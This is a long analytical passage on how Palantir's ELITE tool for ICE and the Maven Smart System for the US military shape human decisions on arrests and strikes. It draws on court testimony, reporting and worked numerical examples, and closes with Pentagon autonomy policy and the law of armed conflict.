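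In May 2026, Palantir's representatives described an even narrower human role in military work. They told Rozouvan that a person could approve a target and the system would connect the sensor to the weapon (*Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*).

Karp has also begun to defend the software by pointing to its controls. In February 2026, *Palantir defends surveillance tech as US government contracts boost sales* (2026) quoted him as saying that freedom from unwarranted surveillance requires a technical system "built to make possible oversight of its own use". Grant had promised to preserve a person's judgment while she used the software, whereas Karp was promising that somebody could check afterwards what she had done with it. Both are useful, but recording a bad decision doesn't improve it. The difference between the two promises has mattered most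 in Palantir's work on immigration.

### What ICE's targeting tool calculates

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), finds and deports people who are in the country unlawfully. In April 2025 it gave Palantir a contract worth almost $30 million for a system called ImmigrationOS. TechRadar's *Palantir to develop “ImmigrationOS” for ICE to speed up deportations* reported that ICE wanted an algorithm for "targeting and enforcement prioritization". In January 2026, 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* revealed a related tool, Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), which had been in use since June 2025 according to DHS's list of its AI systems. It is still unclear which contract paid for the tool.

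ELITE shows users a map of potential targets. According to IBTimes UK, when an officer selects a person, the software displays their photograph, date of birth, alien registration number and last known address, with a score from 0 to 100 for how reliable the address is. The addresses come from several government sources, including the health department. Fortune (2026) reported that they include data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

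The language model has a small part in this. According to DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in the department's 2025 AI inventory, the model extracts addresses from hard-to-search criminal records and warrants. Officers then review the leads and decide which to pursue. 404 Media reports that supervisors approve the selections.

Even extracting an address can require judgment. An old arrest record might list a man's own flat, his employer's workshop and his mother's house, where he was staying at the time. An officer reading the whole record would see all three and might notice that the flat was nine years out of date. If the model gives the officer only the mother's address and a number, the officer misses the kind of detail Licklider could learn by converting his data by hand.

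If a score of 80 meant an 80 per cent chance that the target lived at the address, officers who visited 50 addresses with that score would find about ten where the target did not live. Nobody outside the agency knows whether the score works like this. *From Records to Raids*, a legal analysis (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026), found that the public record still lacks information on ELITE's accuracy, precise data sources and safeguards for human review. Even a perfectly accurate score would not establish whether ICE may lawfully arrest the person who lives there.

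ELITE's user guide, which 404 Media obtained, describes the tool's purpose as "identifying and prioritizing high-value targets". None of the reports describes a numerical priority score for each person, so it would be wrong to call ELITE a deportation score. ELITE may not need such a score, because choosing what to show on a map can also set priorities.

In one imaginary district, 40 people have final orders of removal and 360 others have had some contact with the immigration system. In a second, 45 people have removal orders and 15 others have had such contact. If the map shows only people with removal orders, the second district looks slightly more promising to an officer deciding where to go. If the officer turns that filter off, the map shows 400 markers in the first district and 60 in the second. The first now looks like the obvious choice, although nine in ten of the people marked there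 have no removal order. The officer chooses freely in both cases, using the same records and software.

### The Oregon arrests

Testimony in an Oregon lawsuit over warrantless arrests in late 2025 suggests that this example is plausible. According to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, an officer compared ELITE to Google Maps and said it plotted people with an "immigration nexus". This could mean little more than a past dealing with the immigration authorities, so it could include lawful immigrants who had become citizens. The judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, highlighted testimony that ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate", though the testimony came without an error rate.

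In the operation at the centre of the case, the Portland field office sent officers to an apartment complex that one of them called "target rich". They checked number plates at random, saw a man get into a white van, and concluded that its registered owner was on a target list. They followed the van without confirming who was driving. During the arrests, an officer photographed a woman and ran her face through a separate app, which returned only a "similar person" for the first photograph and somebody else for a second.

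Officers used ELITE to find areas with many potential targets, but the case does not show that ELITE chose the van or that a better map would have prevented the arrests. The field office's "intelligence" may have come partly from other sources, and the number-plate check was a separate step. One agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, which would have encouraged hasty decisions whatever software the team used. In February 2026, Kasubhai granted a preliminary injunction because the plaintiffs were likely to prove that ICE's arrests had been unlawful.

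DHS first presumed that ELITE was a high-impact AI system, but then decided it was not. A high-impact label would have required extra risk management under White House rules. The department reasoned that the tool outputs only standardised addresses, that officers check them, and that they are not a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect individuals.

This reasoning works for decisions about whether to arrest a particular person, because an officer also uses other information, but much less well for decisions about where to send officers. If a citizen lives in a building that ICE watches before dawn, officers may check her number plate because of a map on which she does not appear.

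The argument also relies on the officers who do the checking. In *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, Loftus (2026) drew on interviews with five ICE officials and reported that every deportation officer has ELITE on their phone. One recently hired officer said that new staff could use it before their background checks were finished. ICE had hired more than 12,000 people in an expedited drive and cut its training. These officers are unlikely to know much about the weaknesses of the records behind an address.

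### Who does what in each system

The table places the Los Angeles points, the AIP video, the agent in the valve example and ELITE on the four functions.

| Function | Los Angeles points | AIP launch video | AIP agent set to "Automatic" | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Officers fill in cards and software combines the records | Software raises the alert and the operator asks for more | Software retrieves the data that the planner may see | Software combines agencies' records and a model extracts addresses |
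| Analysing | A fixed formula adds up the points | A model suggests what the enemy unit is | A model works out which order can't wait | Software scores addresses and draws the map |
| Choosing | Analysts and officers choose, guided by the ranking | A model offers three options and a commander picks one | A model chooses among actions that people defined | Officers select leads and supervisors approve them |
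| Acting | Officers stop people | Soldiers carry out the attack | Software changes the data | Officers make arrests |

Only the automatic agent chooses and acts in individual cases without a person. People still did both in the other three, so Palantir could truthfully say that people made the decisions. Most of the change since early Gotham was in analysis, because an officer using ELITE can start with a map of people whom the software has already found, located and scored.

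ICE also uses language models earlier in its work. According to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, a model summarises tips from the public before an analyst reads them, and helps staff find those recommended for urgent categories. Wired reported in January 2026 that this was Palantir's software too. Analysts can still open the full tips, but they probably won't open them all in the order they arrived.

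### Palantir's reply and the argument over defaults

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked Palantir how its work for ICE fitted its human rights policy. In a letter of 6 March 2026, Palantir (2026) replied that ELITE finds the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final orders of removal or serious criminal charges, and that its purpose is not to find places where many people might be detained. The company described its role as "data integration" and said ICE could use only data it had lawful access to. It added that the data help officers see whether a court has suspended someone's removal or their status rules it out. This is a fair point, since an officer without that information would probably make more wrongful arrests.

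Courtney Bowman, Palantir's head of privacy engineering, signed the eight-page letter. It relies on the law, on agreements between departments and on what Bowman called an "indelible audit log" of everything users do. It doesn't use the word "augment" or mention human judgment. In an older, undated reply to critics, Palantir made a similar argument about responsibility, saying that it doesn't carry out independent analysis on its customers' behalf. On this account, the customer decides what to look for and how to use the results, and the software keeps a record.

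EFF answered that the sworn testimony in Oregon contradicts the company's description of ELITE. It also pointed to an instruction in the user guide for "Special Operations", telling operators to disable filters so that the map shows every target in a dataset. If operators have to turn filters off, the normal view is narrower and the customer chose to widen it, much as Palantir maintains. But the wide view was also an intended use with written instructions, which is hard to reconcile with the company's statement about the tool's purpose.

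The deeper disagreement is over whether a customer who controls the settings also controls the decision. Biometric Update wrote of digital tools "narrowing the field" before agents made quick decisions on the ground. Any map or list starts with some filter and order, and a busy user will tend to take what comes first. An agency can change the default, but the officer with the phone may not know that the same people could be sorted another way. Palantir is right that it does not choose whom to arrest, but whoever sets the default, at Palantir or at ICE, influences who is considered for arrest. Neither organization has published how the defaults were chosen.

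An audit log could help settle such questions, since it might show how often officers disabled the filters, how long they looked at a person's record, and how many selections their supervisors refused. If supervisors approved 2,000 selections and refused three, the approvals would deserve a closer look. But the log belongs to the agency whose conduct is in question, and EFF argued that logs protect people only if somebody uses them to find harm and then changes the system. EFF had asked Palantir what reports of misuse the company had received and what it had changed as a result. Palantir gave no examples and said that its contracts limited what it could disclose.

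Recording a judgment in a log also does not test whether it is correct. In January 2026, an ICE agent in Maine created records on eight people who had been observing arrests, because he believed they might threaten officers. He entered them in Palantir's case management system for ICE, which is separate from ELITE. Biometric Update's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* reports that the government admitted one entry, containing Carlyn Williams's name and vehicle, led officers to stop her at the Canadian border in March. The system could presumably show which person made the original judgment and when, but the officers at the border had only the entry.

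## How a target passes through the Maven Smart System

The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine sensor data, detect possible targets and manage strikes on them. A strike can't be reversed, whereas an ICE officer can discover that an address from ELITE is wrong by going there, and ICE can release someone it arrested by mistake. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described Maven as a decision support system, meaning software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes.

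Officials say little about how Maven works. Much of the public record comes from their demonstrations and from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book *Project Maven* (2026) draws on more than 200 interviews. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an extract from the book, Manson (2026) recalled spending almost a year trying to persuade Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who had run the project, to talk to her. He then spoke to her every Friday for a year, so her account of the early years relies partly on what he told her.

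### From drone video to targeting

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones filmed far more than its analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes five people who stared at drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. Manson concluded that targeting had been the intention from the start, although officials said publicly that the project had nothing to do with it. Cukor wanted a digital map, similar to Google Earth, on which an operator could click a white dot, take its coordinates and attack it.

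Cukor already thought much as Palantir did. According to Probasco, he had written a paper on how human and computer-based intelligence systems complement each other. He had known Palantir since about 2009, but he first wanted Google. *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with Manson, describes how Google's cloud division took on the work, then declined to renew its contract in 2018 after employees protested against helping the military.

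Cukor then flew to Palantir and asked its engineers to build the map. They were reluctant to make only a display because they also wanted to analyse the data. Over about six months, in competition with other companies, Palantir developed a pilot that became the Maven Smart System. Some people accused Cukor of favouring Palantir. He denied it, and as far as Manson knows, nobody upheld the accusation.

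In May 2024 the Army gave Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract to extend the system to thousands of users in five commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September. This status gives the system its own line in the defence budget, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that all the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport, were already using Maven when Feinberg gave the order.

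The number of Maven users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by 22 September, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Jon Harper, 2026). *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reported on 30 November that NATO had bought a version of the system and Poland had signed a contract for one.

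### From sensor data to a nominated target

Suppose a truck carrying a rocket launcher has stopped under trees beside a farmhouse. The truck is invented, but the steps below follow Probasco's study, official demonstrations and *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

Maven first gathers data. In 2024, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Such sources can include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written documents. The software puts the data on one map, where a user can switch each type on or off. Staff previously had to consult eight or nine systems and sometimes carried printouts between them.

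Cukor said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Licklider had estimated that he lost 85 per cent of his own time to similar preparation. Cukor's numbers sound more like a figure of speech than a measurement, but if they were right and gathering took no time, commanders could have analysts study each target for about 33 times as long, or study about 33 times as many targets for the same time each as before.

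In the next step, detection, computer-vision models search the video and satellite images and label the objects they find. If a model recognises the launcher, the analyst sees a yellow box around it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, blue outlines mark friendly forces and places the military must not strike. The analyst looks at the picture and confirms or rejects the label.

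This worked badly at first. In Somalia, one of the first places where the military tried it, the model processed each frame of video separately. It could detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next, so the boxes flickered, and it marked so many things that the analysts stopped using it. The project sent someone to work alongside them, and they began to adjust the display. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a coloured blob, since a blob could hide something carried on the shoulder. Eventually an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed.

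An analyst can reject a wrong box, but if the model overlooks the launcher, she may never look at that corner of the picture. Without the model, though, perhaps nobody would have looked at the picture at all. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. At that rate, Maxar's customers would need roughly 31,000 analysts to keep up.

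A correct detection may also be little help in deciding what to do next. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. A Maven algorithm correctly detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, but the detection could not show who was inside. The ground commander called in an attack on the vehicle. A survivor later said that he and the two friends who died were farm labourers on their way home.

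The analyst therefore needs to combine the detection with other intelligence. Suppose she clicks on the truck and adds map layers that show a radio signal intercepted an hour ago within 200 metres of the farm, and a written report of launchers in the district. Together with the yellow box, these are three separate pieces of evidence only if the writer of the report didn't rely on the same intercept. The signal may also have come from a radio belonging to the farmer. The software can line up the records by place and time, but she has to open them to find out whether they are independent, which takes longer than looking at the map.

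If the evidence convinces her, she nominates the truck for a possible strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this step publicly in March 2026. "Left click, right click, left click," he said, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The clicks turn an object on the screen into a "detection" and move it into a digital workflow.

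This saves staff from copying details by hand between systems and probably prevents some copying errors, but they still need to know how the equipment fails. Manson gave Hendrix an example from Afghanistan in 2001, long before Maven. A device for calling in strikes ran out of power. When it came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile hit the American team.

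Soldiers next review the nominated targets. In Probasco's description, they select the valid targets they can legally attack and rank them by priority. For the truck, a reviewer would want to know whether anyone is in the farmhouse and whether the truck is still there. Stanley's account, as DefenseScoop reported it, went from the workflow to the choice of weapon without mentioning this review. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the video was like an extended commercial for Palantir, and that viewers had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war. The demonstration is good evidence of the system's features, but not of how carefully people use them.

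### From the choice of weapon to the damage

Maven's recommendation tool then proposes and ranks the aircraft, artillery or other forces that could attack the truck. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel before selecting one.

Suppose the first option is an aircraft four minutes away with a large bomb, and the second is a drone eleven minutes away with a small missile. The seven-minute difference may matter most if the launcher is about to fire, but otherwise the drone may be the better choice because its smaller missile puts the farmhouse at less risk. CSIS notes that Maven can also show where civilians are, but a user who sees only the ranking can't tell how much weight, if any, the ranking gives them. In Rovira's experiment, accuracy fell steeply under this arrangement when the advice was wrong.

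The request then goes up the chain of command, and a commander approves or refuses it. Maven can show users different information depending on their role and security clearance, which makes it easier to work with allies. The person approving a strike may therefore have different information from the analyst who nominated the target. An allied officer, for instance, might see the truck's position but not the intercepted signal.

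Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report that Newsmax republished as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). The sequence of steps fits that description, since a person confirms the label, nominates the target, picks the weapon and approves the attack. By the time of approval, however, the software has shaped nearly everything on the commander's screen.

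Once the commander approves, a user can send the order from the same system. A pilot or gun crew still carries it out, probably with little more information than a position and a choice of munition. In a recent exercise, a rocket artillery unit received targeting data through Maven while it practised loading its launcher onto a transport plane, according to the US Department of War.

The former official who criticised the demonstration thought it mattered a great deal whether Maven stayed a tool for finding targets and handing them to people or became one for commanding forces, calling these "two fundamentally different things". CSIS's description suggests the difference is already narrowing, since the same screen covers both.

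Finally, analysts use drone and satellite images to see what the strike did, and Maven stores their assessment. PayPal eventually learned from a charge-back that it had let a bad payment through. These images are less reliable for discovering that a target was misidentified. A burnt-out farm lorry may look much like a burnt-out rocket launcher, and the people who called the target a launcher will expect to see one. Somebody may have to visit the farm or talk to its owner to discover the mistake.

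### Who supplies the algorithms

Palantir built the interface and the workflow, but other organizations have supplied much of the AI in Maven. Probasco counted at least 21 software and AI companies that had taken part, and her interviewees thought there might have been as many as 70. The companies included Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Maxar and smaller firms such as Clarifai. Another contractor, ECS Federal, added and dropped suppliers over 90-day cycles of development and testing, and the project sometimes gave several suppliers the same task. The MORSE Corporation tested the results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handled Maven's imagery work, also produced computer-vision models.

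One company's model may therefore place the yellow box, while Palantir's designers decide what it looks like and what the analyst can do next. If the box is wrong, she may not know whose model drew it. In the exercises Probasco studied, soldiers sometimes switched off an algorithm when they noticed it had become less accurate, and they could ask the developers for an improved version when the weather affected performance.

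### What language models add

Maven uses language models through AIP, and Anthropic's Claude was the first model used this way on the military's classified networks. According to CSIS, the tools include one for asking questions about uploaded documents and another for setting up assistants with access to a unit's own information. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models could help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. They could also search thousands of detections for patterns over time.

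In Manson's reporting, computer-vision models find targets in video, and Claude, a language model, speeds up the work around them. In the example, Claude might report that similar trucks had stopped at the same farm on three nights that week. This would be valuable if true, but it would also put another layer between the analyst and the records. She would have to open three nights of detections to check whether they showed the same kind of truck.

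An anonymous official at the agency told Manson that language models had made targeting five times as fast, after computer vision had already made it ten times as fast. GZERO Media (2026) gave her figures as about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. Neither source explains what counts as processing a target, and the numbers come from people involved in the programme.

Claude's future in Maven is uncertain, largely because Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about how the military may use it. Anthropic refused to permit "any lawful use" because it wanted to keep restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to provide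 models for classified networks, but CSIS could not establish which, if any, would be used in Maven.

### How fast it is

The best-known measure of Maven's efficiency comes from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the system in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco reported that a targeting cell of about 20 people had matched the performance of a cell with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. The Iraq cell was reputed to be the most efficient in US military history.

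That result is impressive but rough. Probasco based the study on interviews and a visit to an exercise between June 2023 and February 2024, and did not say how anyone had measured the two cells' performance. The Iraq cell was fighting a war, while the 20-person cell was taking part in an exercise. The 20 people also had help from engineers working alongside them and from the companies whose staff had built and trained the algorithms. Many of the Iraq cell's 2,000 people may have been doing by hand work that those companies later put into software.

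The table lists the main figures for speed. The last column is the average time per target, which is the length of the period divided by the number of targets.

| Source | What it counts | Number | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press reports, 2024 | Targets handled without Maven | 30 an hour | 120 seconds |
| Press reports, 2024 | Targets handled with Maven | 80 an hour | 45 seconds |
| Probasco, 2024 | Decisions the Army hoped to make | 1,000 an hour | 3.6 seconds |
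| GZERO Media, 2026 | Targets processed before language models | 1,000 a day | 86 seconds |
| GZERO Media, 2026 | Targets processed with language models | 5,000 a day | 17 seconds |
| Jon Harper, 2026 | Targets struck in Iran | 13,000 in 38 days | 253 seconds |

The rows don't form a single trend. One desk handling 80 targets an hour around the clock would process 1,920 a day, nearly twice what the whole system supposedly managed before it used language models. The figures from the press reports and GZERO Media must therefore be based on different counts.

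The fall from 120 to 45 seconds also doesn't show that people think less about each target. Suppose an analyst without Maven spent 100 seconds finding records and 20 judging them. If she now spends 10 seconds finding records and 35 judging them, she is both much faster and more careful. But she could equally be spending 5 seconds judging them and 40 clicking through the workflow. Showing which is happening would require the Army to publish how long people spend looking at the evidence. CSIS says Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it offers no measurement of either.

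At 1,000 decisions an hour, one commander would have 3.6 seconds for each, which is too little time to make them properly. If a cell of 20 shared the work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision if only one person was needed for each, or an average of 24 seconds if each needed an analyst, a reviewer and a commander. The goal of 1,000 included decisions to dismiss a target, and some of those would be easy.

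In August 2024, C4ISRNet quoted a general as saying that the corps could now pass on a target in under a minute. In March 2026, the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that Maven could generate 1,000 recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. The Army's goal is also 1,000 an hour, but it counts decisions rather than recommendations, so the figure doesn't show that the Army has reached it. If anything, it shows that the software could easily produce more targets than the staff can consider.

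### How accurate it is

There is less public evidence on accuracy, and it is older. International Business Times Australia's *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* cites unnamed reports that experienced analysts classify targets correctly 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. These figures date from 2024, so they may no longer describe the system. Reporting that year also said Maven was less accurate in snow.

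An average success rate is of limited use because the models depend heavily on their surroundings. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, models with a success rate of 70 per cent in Afghanistan reached only 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow earth. A model trained in one region may therefore fail when a war begins in another, and training one algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images.

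The base rate matters here too. In an area with 50 launchers and 5,000 ordinary trucks, a model that finds 60 per cent of the launchers and wrongly marks 2 per cent of the trucks would draw 130 boxes, 30 around launchers and 100 around trucks. Suppose an analyst then checks every box and is right 84 per cent of the time about both. If her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, she would keep about 25 launchers and 16 trucks.

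She has done what Palantir promises people will do and removed 84 of the model's 100 false alarms. Yet about two in five of the vehicles she passes on are ordinary trucks, and half of the launchers have been missed. The 2 per cent is an invented figure, and the results would be far better in a column of tanks. The example shows why the intercepted signals and other records matter so much, and why a cell that skips them to save time would make many more mistakes than its analysts' accuracy suggests.

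People who use Maven have been candid about its weaknesses. John Cogbill, then deputy commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, gave it a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*. It has probably improved since then, and CSIS writes that by all accounts it has improved dramatically. But the figures officials have given for 2026 are about speed and volume.

### Ukraine and Iran

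Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave Maven its first large test. The US European Command set up a targeting cell with people from the 18th Airborne Corps. The algorithms were not ready for snow or for Russian tanks, particularly tanks whose turrets had been blown off, so the team gathered new satellite images and asked the technology companies to retrain the models overnight. The team used the long column of tanks approaching Kyiv as training material. The military kept about two dozen of its more than 1,500 algorithms for Ukraine.

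The Americans passed what they found to the Ukrainians as "points of information", a phrase meant to fall just short of the legal definition of a target. Manson told Bateman that the Ukrainians sometimes acted within seconds of an American finding something. American software and analysts did much of the gathering and analysis, but the Ukrainians decided whether to fire and carried out the strikes.

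Karp went further in February 2023, when he said that Palantir was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. The claim is hard to test because doing so would require a record of how Ukrainian forces found each target, which armies at war have good reasons not to publish. Manson's account supports the narrower conclusion that Maven helped after a poor start, and that the American officers who wanted more AI used the experience to argue for it.

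The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 was much larger. Central Command reported striking 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In September, Stanley gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days and said Maven had helped. Central Command has said that AI tools cut some processes from days or hours to as little as seconds. It did not name Maven, but Manson reported separately that the command was using both Maven and Claude.

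These official figures count the targets that US forces struck. They don't show how many of those targets Maven found, or how many would have been on a list without it. After the first day, US forces struck an average of about 324 targets a day, less than a third of the first day's total. One would expect this drop if planners had chosen many of the first day's targets before the war. The drop also suggests that finding targets was not the main limit on later strikes, especially if Maven could really process 5,000 a day. Aircraft, munitions or review time may have mattered more.

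CSIS called the first day's 1,000 strikes a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but did not name the earlier campaign it was using for comparison. Two people at Palantir, which supplies Maven, made similar claims. Sankar said US forces could do more than twice as much each day with far fewer analysts, and Louis Mosley, who runs the company's British and European business, called platforms like Maven "instrumental to the management of the conflict". Manson, who has no commercial interest in Maven, thinks AI is enabling combat on a new scale, but she pointed out that the 1,000 strikes were not necessarily due to AI. She added that the United States had not yet achieved its aims in Iran, despite the number of targets.

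### Maven beside Igor

Like PayPal's Igor, Maven searches far more material than people could review and gives them the cases it selects.

| Function | Igor at PayPal | Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Software records every payment | Software combines well over a hundred feeds |
| Analysing | A program picks suspicious payments and draws the graph, and an investigator interprets it | Models detect and label objects, and an analyst confirms the label and compares other sources |
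| Choosing | An investigator decides whether to stop the money | People nominate and approve targets, and software ranks the weapons |
| Acting | Software freezes the accounts | Software passes on the order, and crews carry out the strike |

In one respect, Maven leaves more to people than PayPal's fraud system did. Ordinary payments went through unless somebody stopped them, but in the process officials describe, the truck is not struck unless a person nominates it and a commander approves. A backlog in Maven therefore leads to fewer strikes, rather than to more fraud as it did at PayPal. A commander under fire will not see fewer strikes as harmless, so there is still pressure to clear the backlog.

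PayPal's investigators could also reverse a mistaken hold, whereas nobody can undo a strike, and they had more time than the targeting cells. The cells spend less than a minute on parts of the process, far less than the ten minutes Licklider allowed a commander.

The larger change is that the software now starts the analysis. In early Gotham, the analyst formed the hypothesis, as Licklider had proposed. In Maven, the yellow box is a hypothesis, that this object is a rocket launcher, and the analyst tests it. An analyst can still form her own hypothesis and search the map for evidence, but a cell that aims for 1,000 decisions an hour will leave her little time to do so.

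Manson found that Maven's developers counted six points at which people took part in the cycle that leads to a strike. According to her reporting from 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing people at three of these points, and people were becoming supervisors at a fourth. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

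## What rules on military AI require of the human decision

A commander who approves a strike in Maven has formally made a decision, even if she spent four seconds on it. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, requires human judgment over the use of force, but it was written mainly for weapons that choose their own targets. The law of armed conflict covers every attack, whatever software the commander used, and requires her to know a good deal about the target.

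### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Ash Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the directive in 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a given model do not.

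The classification determines how much scrutiny a weapon gets. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a similar panel must approve them again before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons skip this review unless they also have an autonomous mode. The directive bans no weapons, though Lawfare notes a widespread belief, even inside the Pentagon, that it bans some.

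Whichever kind a weapon is, its design must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define the phrase, as the Arms Control Association pointed out, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities. The vagueness is deliberate. US diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

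The amount of human judgment required can reasonably vary, since defending a ship at sea differs from bombing a town. But unless the Pentagon decides in advance how much judgment a given kind of strike needs, the standard is hard to break, because the Pentagon can describe both an hour's review and a few seconds' glance as appropriate.

The distinction between the two kinds of weapon can become unclear during an attack. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm starts searching for individual tanks, it is unclear whether a person has still selected the targets, or whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible for an unlawful strike.

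On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the wording discussed here is from 2023. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask what would reduce the risks if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment over force. Congress has also passed a provision on notification of waivers from the directive, listed in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

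In April 2026, officials approved a revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report on NDTV. Such systems would go beyond the fifth level of Sheridan's scale, at which the machine acts only if a person consents. The doctrine describes a current practice in which people initiate actions, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

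### Why software that recommends targets falls largely outside

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to "systems that are not weapon systems". Maven does not itself fire weapons, so on the simplest reading it is exempt. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* observes that people still think of the category as the drone or missile that delivers the force, although the software that assigns targets may matter more.

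Maven could arguably count instead as part of a larger weapon system, because the directive leaves the definition of "weapon system" to a military dictionary. The weapon would then probably be semi-autonomous. Maven's functions closely match those the directive allows semi-autonomous weapons to perform: identifying potential targets, bringing them to an operator's attention and ranking the ones selected, provided the operator keeps control over selection.

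In that case Maven would avoid the senior review but would have to meet the directive's other requirements. Several would be useful, including realistic testing, an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain. An analyst who doesn't know whose model drew a yellow box, or a commander who can't tell how civilians factor into a ranking of weapons, would have grounds for complaint.

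The classification depends heavily on the approval step. If the military removed that step and let the software select targets and fire, the combined system would fit the definition of an autonomous weapon. Cutting the commander's time from ten minutes to ten seconds would not change the classification, but it could limit her judgment almost as much as removing the step.

CSIS proposes that the definition cover any software that can select and engage targets without a person. The directive would then apply to a fully automated chain from sensor to weapon, but not to Maven as officials describe it, because people still nominate and approve the targets. A rule for Maven would have to set a standard for the quality of those decisions. The June memorandum also ordered a separate policy for governing AI in national security systems, which might be a better place for such a rule.

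### What the law of armed conflict requires a commander to know

A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out the main duties. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions. The duties fall on the people who plan or decide on an attack, so they apply to Maven's users even if the directive does not apply to Maven.

Distinction means attacking only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. The commander therefore needs to know whether the truck carries a rocket launcher. If it is unclear whether something normally civilian, such as a house, has a military use, the protocol requires the commander to presume that it doesn't. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual has required a similar presumption since 2023.

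The law sets no percentage for how sure a commander must be. In the earlier calculation, the analyst confirmed 41 vehicles as launchers, but only 25 were. A commander who knew this error rate would find it hard to justify a strike based only on the label and the analyst's confirmation. If she didn't know it, she might think the same evidence was quite strong.

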